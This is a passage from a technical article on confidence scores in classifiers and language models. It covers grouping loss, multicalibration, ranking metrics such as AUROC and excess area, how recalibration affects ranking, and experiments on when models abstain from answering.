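The last column uses bounds that Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) proved. The bounds depend only on the accuracy at the score, the grouping loss and the payoffs, so an evaluator can calculate them without knowing which answers belong to which group. When accuracy equals the threshold exactly, any grouping loss is certain to reduce the expected payoff. When accuracy is further from the threshold, the same grouping loss may not reduce it at all, as in the first row.

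### Estimating what the scores hide

Nobody can observe the true chance that a particular answer is correct, which makes grouping loss harder to measure than ECE. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, estimate a lower bound by looking for groups of answers that have similar scores but different accuracy:

1. Sort the answers into bins by score, as for a reliability diagram.
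2. Within each bin, use half of the answers to train a decision tree, which splits them into regions with different accuracy. The tree uses the activations near the end of the network.
3. Measure the accuracy of each region on the other half of the answers.
4. Calculate the variance of these accuracies around the accuracy of the whole bin.
5. Subtract one correction for noise and another for the width of the bin.

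Using separate halves keeps chance patterns found by the tree from being mistaken for real groups. The correction for noise is needed because small regions differ in accuracy by chance. Suppose a bin contains two regions of 20 answers each, with 19 right in one and 13 in the other. The raw variance is 0.0225, and subtracting a correction of about 0.003 gives an estimate of 0.019. The correction for bin width removes differences that the scores already reflect, such as those between answers scored 0.81 and 0.89.

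The result is a lower bound because accuracy can still vary within a region. A high estimate is evidence of a problem, but a low one may only mean that the tree did not separate the relevant groups.

The researchers tested 15 pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, which recalibration did not change. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, looked well calibrated after recalibration but was strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on the rest. The groups seemed to reflect how realistic the images were or the kind of rendition they showed.

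The same method detected little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A text classifier showed a similar contrast, with grouping loss on five topics absent from its training data and no evidence of it on the five topics it was trained on. Good calibration on familiar data may therefore be most misleading when queries differ from that data.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for the same problem in language models. They asked Mistral-7B, a small model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence in each answer by its consistency with other sampled answers. The overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. But when they split the answers by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese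 people. Answers about famous people were also better calibrated than answers about obscure ones.

The estimated grouping loss in that test was tiny, about 0.001 on the Brier scale from 0 to 1. (The paper reports 0.0021 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.) But the estimate is only a lower bound, and a small group adds little to an average over all answers, however bad its scores are. Someone who needs to know whether confidence is reliable for a particular group should therefore measure that group directly. Chen and colleagues then recalibrated the scores separately for each group, which improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

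### Multicalibration

Recalibrating by group is simple if every answer belongs to exactly one group. Real groups overlap, since a question can be about medicine, about law and in French all at once. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, overlapping or not:

P(correct | score = p, answer is in group g) = p, for every score p and every group g on the list.

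The usual procedure repeatedly searches for the combination of a group and a score with the largest product of share and squared gap. The share is the fraction of all answers in that combination, and the gap is the difference between their score and their actual accuracy. The procedure replaces the score of those answers with their accuracy, then searches again, because correcting one group can miscalibrate another that overlaps with it. Each correction lowers the Brier score by that product, so the loop can't go on forever. In the example with a shared score of 0.80, two corrections each lower the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125, and together they remove the whole grouping loss of 0.0225.

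Multicalibration covers only the groups on the list, and answers within a listed group can still differ in ways the list doesn't capture. The guarantee is also weak for small groups. In a common definition, the average squared gap within a group may be as large as a tolerance α divided by the group's share of the queries. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be up to 0.045 in a group with half of the queries, but up to 0.32 in a group with 1%. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the calibration error of the worst group without weighting it by size.

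A longer list of groups needs more labelled data. Twenty groups and 10 score bins make 200 combinations, so getting 20 answers in each would require 4,000 labelled answers if the groups did not overlap. Even then, an accuracy of 80% measured on 20 answers has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so many of the corrections would mostly reflect noise.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) recalibrated separately in each region found by the decision tree from their grouping-loss estimate, so they needed no list of named groups. On the hate-speech datasets, this took far less computation than fine-tuning the model or training another model on top of it, but improved decisions less. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than the simplest one, as one would expect if the remaining losses come from grouping. ECE, the Brier score and other common metrics explained at most 10% of the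 variation in how much the stronger methods gained over recalibration, while an estimate based on grouping loss explained about half.

### Predicting a system's own errors

An operator might keep the confidence scores unchanged and train a second model to predict when the first one will be wrong. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is essentially the same as looking for failures of multicalibration.

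A confidence score already implies a prediction of its own error. If an answer with a score of p has a chance p of being right, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a score of 0.80. A second model is only useful if it can improve on this figure. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference between the actual squared error and the implied one is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

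The right-hand side is the ordinary calibration gap for one answer, y − p, times a number that depends only on the score. To predict the difference, the second model has to identify a group of answers for which y − p does not average to zero, which means the scores are miscalibrated on that group.

In the example with a shared score of 0.80, the actual average squared error is 0.07 in the stronger group and 0.25 in the weaker one, although the score implies 0.16 for both. A second model that can distinguish the groups can predict the actual values. It does so using information about the system's errors that the confidence score lacks, and that information would be enough to correct the score.

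The theorem also shows that if the second model lowers the average squared error of the prediction by d, it reveals a multicalibration failure of at least d/2. Conversely, a failure of size b, weighted by 1 − 2p, yields an error predictor that improves on the implied figure by at least b².

What the second model can detect depends on its inputs. If its only input is the score, it can detect only ordinary miscalibration, so it can't improve on the implied error when ECE is zero. If it is also given the question, it can detect failures of multicalibration. With new information, it can do better still. The paper's example is a hospital that uses a purchased model to read X-rays but also has its own doctors' notes, which the model's developers never saw.

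For abstention, then, a separate error detector and a better confidence score are not really rival solutions. If a detector trained on the same inputs clearly predicts errors better than the score does, the operator can use what the detector has learned to improve the score.

The equivalence fails at a score of 0.5, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero. The squared error there is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so an error predictor can't detect miscalibration. A system that scores every answer 0.5 predicts its own squared error perfectly, even if all its answers are right. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several measures of error that miss miscalibration at different scores.

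On two tabular datasets, one about credit defaults and one about bank marketing, error predictors also gained more when the original model was less well calibrated on its worst subgroup. They gained almost nothing, even within subgroups, for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall. Those were simple classifiers with a fixed set of inputs, whereas language models answer much more varied questions, which leaves more room for hidden groups.

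### Grouping answers by how a model reasoned

Recent work has found such groups in the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) took confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers and multicalibrated them by topic. They then added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. They used another language model to sort the reasoning into these groups.

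One result closely matches the invented example with a shared score of 0.80. Among answers about computer security with a score between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. The scores had already been multicalibrated by topic, yet accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers. The published percentages imply that the less accurate group had about 34 answers, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 67%, which is still well below its average confidence of 75.6%.

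The next table gives Brier scores on questions that the researchers did not use to fit the corrections. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, and TriviaQA and PopQA have short factual questions.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibration by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
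| Multicalibration by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Multicalibration by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration accounts for between 65% and 86% of the total improvement, so it is the place to start. The further reduction of 0.025 to 0.046 is roughly the grouping loss that the topic and reasoning groups recovered. It would hardly show up in an overall ECE, because ordinary recalibration already brings that close to zero.

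The reasoning groups were more useful than topics on every test except PopQA, which asks about facts of varying obscurity and where topics were more useful. Correcting for reasoning also improved calibration within topics, even though the method didn't use topic labels. Fedorova and colleagues found that, in all six topics they singled out, ordinary recalibration left the scores too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not.

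The method needs only some stable relation between the written reasoning and the errors, so the reasoning does not have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. But adding groups does not always help. The researchers prove that a new group must reveal errors the existing groups miss in order to help, but not that this is enough.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that judge which of two responses is better. It forms groups from a numerical representation of each comparison, so nobody has to name them in advance. The paper proves a limit on the remaining bias for any group whose errors can be recovered from that representation, and shows that naming known groups can further reduce errors for those groups.

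All these methods need labelled answers to the kind of queries the system will receive. When Fedorova and colleagues applied corrections from one benchmark to another, those that used the reasoning groups transferred fairly well, but each set of corrections still worked best on the benchmark it came from.

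## How well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones

Suppose a hospital has enough staff to check 200 of every 1,000 answers. Its system should send staff the 200 answers with the lowest confidence scores, and that choice depends only on the order of the scores. Systems B and C from the previous section would both choose the 200 from the same 400 answers, although B is perfectly calibrated and C has an ECE of 0.254. System A gives every answer the same score, so it would have to choose at random.

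### AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 on average if the scores are random.

All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. B gives 0.95 confidence to 570 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and 0.325 to 130 right answers and 270 wrong ones. Its 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones form 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

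| Pair | Number of pairs | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer has the higher score | 570 × 270 = 153,900 | 1 |
| Same score | 570 × 30 + 130 × 270 = 52,200 | ½ |
| Wrong answer has the higher score | 130 × 30 = 3,900 | 0 |

B's AUROC is (153,900 + 26,100) / 210,000 = 0.857. C puts the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.857.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right, which makes it useful for comparing systems of different accuracy but a poor guide to the error rate a user will see. If B had the same AUROC but only 300 right answers, divided between the two scores in the same proportions as before, 22% rather than 5% of its high-scoring answers would be wrong.

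AUROC also averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while an operator works at one level of coverage. A system that got 300 of 1,000 answers wrong could give its ten highest scores to wrong answers and order the other 990 perfectly. Its AUROC would be 0.967, but at 1% coverage every answer would be wrong.

AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open-weight language models on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Their AUROC averaged 0.82 in English, but 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the English questions. Much of the 0.82 came from the models being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, so a test with a wider range of difficulty can raise AUROC without any change in the model.

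### The risk-coverage curve and its area

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage when the system first answers the queries it is most confident about. A's risk is 30% throughout. B's is 5% up to a coverage of 60%, then rises to 20.6% at 80% and 30% at 100%. Both curves assume a random choice among tied answers. An operator can use the curve to find the error rate at a planned coverage, or the highest coverage that keeps the error rate acceptable.

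The area under this curve, often called AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It rewards accuracy as well as ranking. To reduce this effect, Geifman and colleagues proposed the excess area in 2019, which subtracts the area for a perfect ordering of the same answers. With accuracy a, a perfect ordering has an area of

1 − a + a ln a,

which is 0.050 for an accuracy of 70%.

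| System | Accuracy | AUROC | Area | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| B | 70% | 0.857 | 0.108 | 0.058 |
| Random scores | 95% | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

In the last row, random scores on a very accurate system have a lower excess area than B's informative scores, so the subtraction isn't enough. For accuracy a, random scores have an excess area of −a ln a, which shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Dividing a system's excess area by that of random scores at the same accuracy always gives 1 for random scores, and gives 0.23 for B.

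A lower excess area can reflect higher accuracy as well as better ranking. Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU. From the 4-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion one, excess area fell from 0.107 to 0.082, and accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5%. Divided by the excess area that random scores would give at the same accuracy, the two values are 0.35 and 0.37, so higher accuracy can account for the whole improvement.

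Both areas also depend heavily on a few very confident answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use an equivalent formula in which each wrong answer adds a weight that depends on its position. For the answer in position k of N, counting from the most confident, the weight is

1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N,

and the area is the sum of these weights over the wrong answers, divided by N. In a test of 1,000 answers, the weight is about 7.5 for the most confident answer and 0.7 for the 500th. One error at the very top therefore counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle, which is a poor match for an operator who plans to answer 80% of queries.

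### The selective classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot look at each level of coverage separately. Their benchmark is an oracle that knows which answers are right and accepts all of those first. For a system with accuracy a, the oracle's selective accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The **selective classification gap** is the oracle's accuracy minus the system's accuracy at the same coverage. Its average over all coverage levels is the excess area.

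No real score can be expected to match the oracle, because some errors are unpredictable from the information available. The gap therefore has two parts, which add up exactly:

gap = (oracle accuracy − best accuracy that any ordering of these answers allows) + ranking regret.

The best ordering sorts answers by their true chance of being correct. **Ranking regret** at a given coverage is how much less accurate a system's accepted answers are than the same number of answers taken from the top of this ordering. The table shows A's ranking regret, assuming B's two groups capture everything anyone could know about the answers in advance.

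| Coverage | Oracle accuracy | Best ordering | System A | Gap | Unavoidable part | Ranking regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 95% | 70% | 30 points | 5 | 25 |
| 80% | 87.5% | 79.4% | 70% | 17.5 points | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the same assumption, B has no ranking regret, and its whole gap is unavoidable. B would have some regret if 300 of its 600 high-scoring answers were certain to be right and the other 300 were right 90% of the time. At 30% coverage, the best ordering would then select only the 300 certain answers and reach 100% accuracy, while B would choose at random among the 600 and average 95%, a regret of 5 points.

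An evaluator can measure the gap directly but not the size of each part of it, because those sizes depend on each answer's true chance of being correct, as grouping loss does.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: labels that nobody could predict from the input, a model too limited for the task, errors in ranking, chance variation in a finite test, and practical problems such as incomplete training or changes in the data. They give a formula for each and present the sum as an upper bound on the gap, but the formula for a limited model misses some errors. Suppose every label has a 20% chance of being 1 and the model always predicts 1. At 20% coverage the gap is 80 percentage points, but the formulas add up to only 20 before the allowance for chance is included. The two-part split doesn't rely on the formula for a limited model.

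### What recalibration does to the order

Most recalibration methods replace each score s with f(s), where f is a function fitted on labelled answers. If f is strictly increasing, the answers stay in the same order, so the 600 most confident answers are the same as before. At a fixed coverage, the system therefore abstains on the same queries and makes the same errors. Its AUROC, risk-coverage curve and ranking regret do not change either. If the threshold is fixed instead, recalibration can change how many answers score above it, which is how it helped system C.

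Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · ln(s / (1 − s)) + b))).

The curve is strictly increasing if a is positive. A negative a would reverse the order, but the fit produces one only if higher confidence tends to go with lower accuracy in the labelled data.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. It divides a model's logits, the raw values from which it computes its probabilities, by T. With two possible answers this is strictly increasing in the confidence score. With three or more it can change the order, because the new score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three options:

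| Question | Probabilities at T = 1 | Top score at T = 1 | Top score at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first answer has two moderately likely alternatives, and both gain probability as the temperature rises. The second has only one serious alternative, which was already almost as likely as the answer itself. The two answers swap places in the confidence ranking at a temperature of about 1.7. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that swaps need finely tuned values and so affect very few answers. Their argument shows that two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures, but this pair stays swapped at every temperature above 1.7, so swaps could be more common than they suggest. Experiments provide better evidence that the effect is small.

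Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the confidence score rises. It never reverses the order of two answers, but it gives every answer on the same step the same score. Each step covers a range where accuracy did not rise with the original score in the labelled data, so some of these ties replace pairs that were in the wrong order. Others remove a real difference that did not show up in the data because the sample was small.

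Histogram binning causes more ties because it sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. Suppose 500 answers fall into one bin, and the more confident half are right 96% of the time and the other half 84%. After binning, all 500 have a score of 0.90, which is perfectly calibrated. If the operator keeps only 250 of them, choosing by the original scores gives 10 errors on average, while choosing at random among the tied answers gives 25. With a single bin for all answers, B becomes identical to A. Its ECE stays at zero and its AUROC drops from 0.857 to 0.5.

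Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so it can reorder answers by confidence, which may improve or worsen the ranking. Rabanser's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, listed binning and vector scaling among the ways to improve ranking. In a later paper, Rabanser and Papernot advise against both, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both methods consistently lowered AUROC.

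These differences help explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, while Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration can make it worse. When there are many classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence, which can account for a small gain. Methods that aim to improve calibration during training change the model itself, so they can improve or damage its ranking as well as its accuracy.

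### Lower ECE without better ranking

Rabanser's thesis reports ECE and excess area for three image classifiers on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, averaged over five training runs. One classifier uses self-adaptive training, which softens doubtful training labels using the network's own predictions. Another is an ensemble that averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.

| Method | Small network: ECE | Excess area | ResNet-18: ECE | Excess area | WideResNet-50: ECE | Excess area |
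|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the ECE and about 1% of the excess area. The ensemble had more than twice the ECE of the temperature-scaled network, but 24% less excess area. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, and higher accuracy alone tends to lower excess area, so ensembles probably improve ranking less than the table suggests. Temperature scaling never changes which answer a network chooses, so its small effect on excess area can't be due to a change in accuracy.

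Grimbly's November 2026 study measured how many questions a model could answer in an African language, deferring the rest to people, while keeping its error rate no higher than in English. The seven models could answer an average of 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). Their AUROC was 0.60 in the African languages, compared with 0.82 in English.

Grimbly then applied Platt scaling separately to each language and model, fitting it on half the questions and testing it on the other half. ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. The models could answer 7.5% of the questions.

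If the same answers had been ranked perfectly, with every right answer above every wrong one, the models could have answered 50.8% of the African-language questions while matching their English accuracy. Under a perfect ranking, accuracy falls to the English level when the share of questions answered equals African-language accuracy divided by English accuracy, and that ratio was about half. Low accuracy therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100% coverage, and imperfect ranking for most of the rest.

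Even 7.6% is optimistic, because Grimbly chose each threshold with the outcomes already known. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But the finding about Platt scaling doesn't depend on model size, since a strictly increasing map cannot change how answers rank by confidence.

### Higher ECE with better deferral

*Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) describes a family of language models that choose among listed options and give a probability for each. In October 2026, Yan and Guo compared three sizes, after temperature scaling, on about 305,000 decisions with known answers. The last column gives the excess area divided by its value for random scores at the same accuracy.

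| Parameters | ECE | Accuracy | Accuracy at 80% coverage | Area | Excess area | Relative to random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.27% | 83.1% | 92.5% | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.123 |
| 2 billion | 0.64% | 84.1% | 93.2% | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.120 |
| 4 billion | 1.00% | 86.0% | 94.7% | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.114 |

The largest of the three models has the highest ECE but is the best choice at every coverage level the paper reports. Someone who chose the model with the lowest ECE for deferral would pick the worst of the three.

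However, most of the largest model's advantage comes from accuracy. Its excess area is 22% lower than the smallest model's, but only about 7% lower when each is measured relative to random scores. The ranking by ECE is also less clear than it looks, because the values pool four subjects. The largest model had the lowest ECE of the three in law and finance, and was nearly tied for the lowest in medicine. The smallest model was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and pooling the subjects partly cancelled these errors.

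In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on five multiple-choice datasets, using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. Most were clearly overconfident, but more accurate models tended to have higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.83. Falcon 7B was right 29% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.52, while GPT-4 Turbo was right 87% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.86.

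However, models with similar accuracy could still differ in AUROC. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both right about 67% of the time, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76.

Plaut and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error (r = −0.21). They expected confidence to get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones as models became more capable, but did not expect calibration to improve. With only 14 models, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.67 to 0.36, so they are weak evidence that calibration does not improve with accuracy. All 14 models are now well out of date, and newer ones have gone through different post-training.

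The study also showed how useful miscalibrated scores can be. Plaut and colleagues picked an abstention threshold for each model using 20 labelled questions, then gave 1 point for a right answer and deducted 2 for a wrong one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When they deducted only 1 point for a wrong answer, GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.3 points, because it was right too often for abstention to help much.

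### What improves ranking

A better ranking requires information that the current confidence score leaves out. An ensemble uses disagreement among its members, which requires training and running several models. A separate error detector can use a model's internal activations, and multicalibration can use features such as the topic of a question or the way the model reasoned.

Grimbly also measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers. Going from 10 samples to 40 raised AUROC by at most 0.024 in the three models tested, while machine-translating the African questions into English raised AUROC by 0.06 and accuracy by 0.09.

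Training can also target the ranking directly. RLCR, described earlier, rewards a language model for right answers and for a low Brier score. Luo and colleagues replaced that reward with RLSR, which is based on the area under the risk-coverage curve. RLSR sorts a batch of 1,536 responses by stated confidence and gives each one the weight from the area formula above. The model's reward is that weight if the answer is right and its negative if the answer is wrong, so the most confident answers bring the largest rewards and penalties.

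The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on questions that require combining several facts. Luo and colleagues computed the last column using only questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong.

| Reward | ECE | Area | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Mean confidence, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.02 |
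| Right answers and Brier score (RLCR) | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.06 |
| Ranking (RLSR) | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.37 |

RLCR produced by far the lowest ECE, but its confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The last column compares the models on the same questions with the same outcomes, so its results suggest that RLSR's lower area reflects better ranking and not just higher accuracy.

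The gains were smaller after training on mathematics, where the area was 0.24 for RLSR and 0.26 for RLCR. On a medical exam that neither model had trained on, Luo and colleagues set thresholds for an accuracy of 75%. RLSR then answered only 3.0% of the test questions and got 78.9% of those right (30 of 38), while RLCR answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right (13 of 18). These are too few answers to show that either method is more accurate.

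Luo and colleagues describe RLSR's higher ECE as a practical tension between calibration and selection. The tension need not last, because an operator with some labelled answers could apply Platt scaling to the RLSR model, which would lower its ECE without changing its ranking. Neither Platt scaling nor any other strictly increasing map can improve the RLCR model's ranking.

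## From a confidence score to the decision to abstain

A confidence score affects what users see only if something acts on it. A language model can decline a question itself, or a separate program can compare each score with a threshold and withhold answers that score below it.

### Whether models use their own confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on confidence when they decide for themselves whether to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to decline. It got 63.7% right, and the researchers recorded its temperature-scaled confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one, and that it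 was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions.

GPT-4o's earlier confidence was the best predictor of which questions it declined. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as the question's difficulty, its content or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

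However, the model did not use its confidence very well. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only slightly higher than before. If its answers had stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for the confidence scores. If that figure holds for these questions, at least 81% of the 434 most confident answers must be right, so a simple confidence threshold would have worked much better than letting the model choose when to answer.

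The researchers looked for a causal effect using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. This requires access to the activations, so they switched to Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, on 500 other questions. Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

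They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But "high confidence" here meant a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the activation pattern may partly encode a tendency to answer. The measure of changed confidence includes the same gap, which nearly determines whether the model declines. The experiment shows that these activations control abstention, but it is less clear that they do so through confidence in the answer.

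In the last phase, the prompt told models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T from 0 to 100. GPT-4o declined more often as T rose, but it did not apply the threshold as stated. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

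Gemma rarely declined to answer under the prompt used for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. The findings therefore apply to models and prompts that already produce abstention, and to multiple-choice answers given without written reasoning.

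Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models analysed, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Yet it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a model's decision to abstain can depend on a poor signal even when a better one is available.

### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve the decision to abstain by changing only the prompt. They asked the model for a confidence score, told it how each outcome would be scored, and added five principles about honesty, evidence and responsibility. In the main version, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4. If q is the chance of being right, answering has the higher expected score when q − (1 − q) > 0.4, or q > 70%. After every abstention, they asked for a best guess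 to see what answer the model had withheld.

The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA. The last column applies the announced payoffs to the published coverage and risk.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
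| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Decline everything | 0% | none | 0.40 |

I-CALM cut GPT-5 mini's error rate among answered questions (its selective risk) by a third, but under I-CALM's own payoffs the model would have scored higher by declining every question. The simple instruction worked best for GPT-5 mini, but it made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions. I-CALM was more useful for Llama, with a selective risk of 51.5%, compared with 57.1% for a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. The gain was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

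Removing the payoffs from the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and its selective risk from 36% to 43%. Removing the request for confidence lowered coverage to 25%.

But the model did not follow the threshold that the payoffs implied. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moved the break-even confidence from 70% to 99.4%, yet selective risk stayed at about 42%. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, abstaining was always the better choice, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. Announced payoffs can make a model more cautious, but an operator cannot rely on them to set a particular threshold.

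### Why models produce errors to begin with

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a theorem about base models. It links generating a valid answer to the apparently easier task of recognizing one.

Suppose the plausible responses consist of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A test draws half its examples from error-free training text and half at random from E, and the task is to label each one valid or not. Any language model can take this test by labelling a response valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that

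generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the cut-off and the share of training text those responses make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error that the model labels valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The argument for valid responses that the model labels as errors uses calibration. If δ is zero, responses below the cut-off have the same total probability in the model as in the training text. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so errors must account for the rest.

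Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model misclassifies all the valid examples, which are half the test. With "I don't know" as a second valid response, the bound on the error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 = 0.995. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

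The paper derives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, such a model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore proves that a base model cannot both match its training text closely and avoid these errors. It doesn't prove that errors are inevitable, because models can abstain, and OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same point.

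The theorem also does not imply that good confidence scores cause errors. δ compares the probabilities of pieces of text at a single cut-off, while ECE compares a confidence score with the accuracy of the answers given that score. A system that answers birthday questions only when its answer is correct, always with a confidence of 1, has an ECE of zero but may have a large δ.

### Tests that reward guessing

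Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it, which makes guessing the better strategy.

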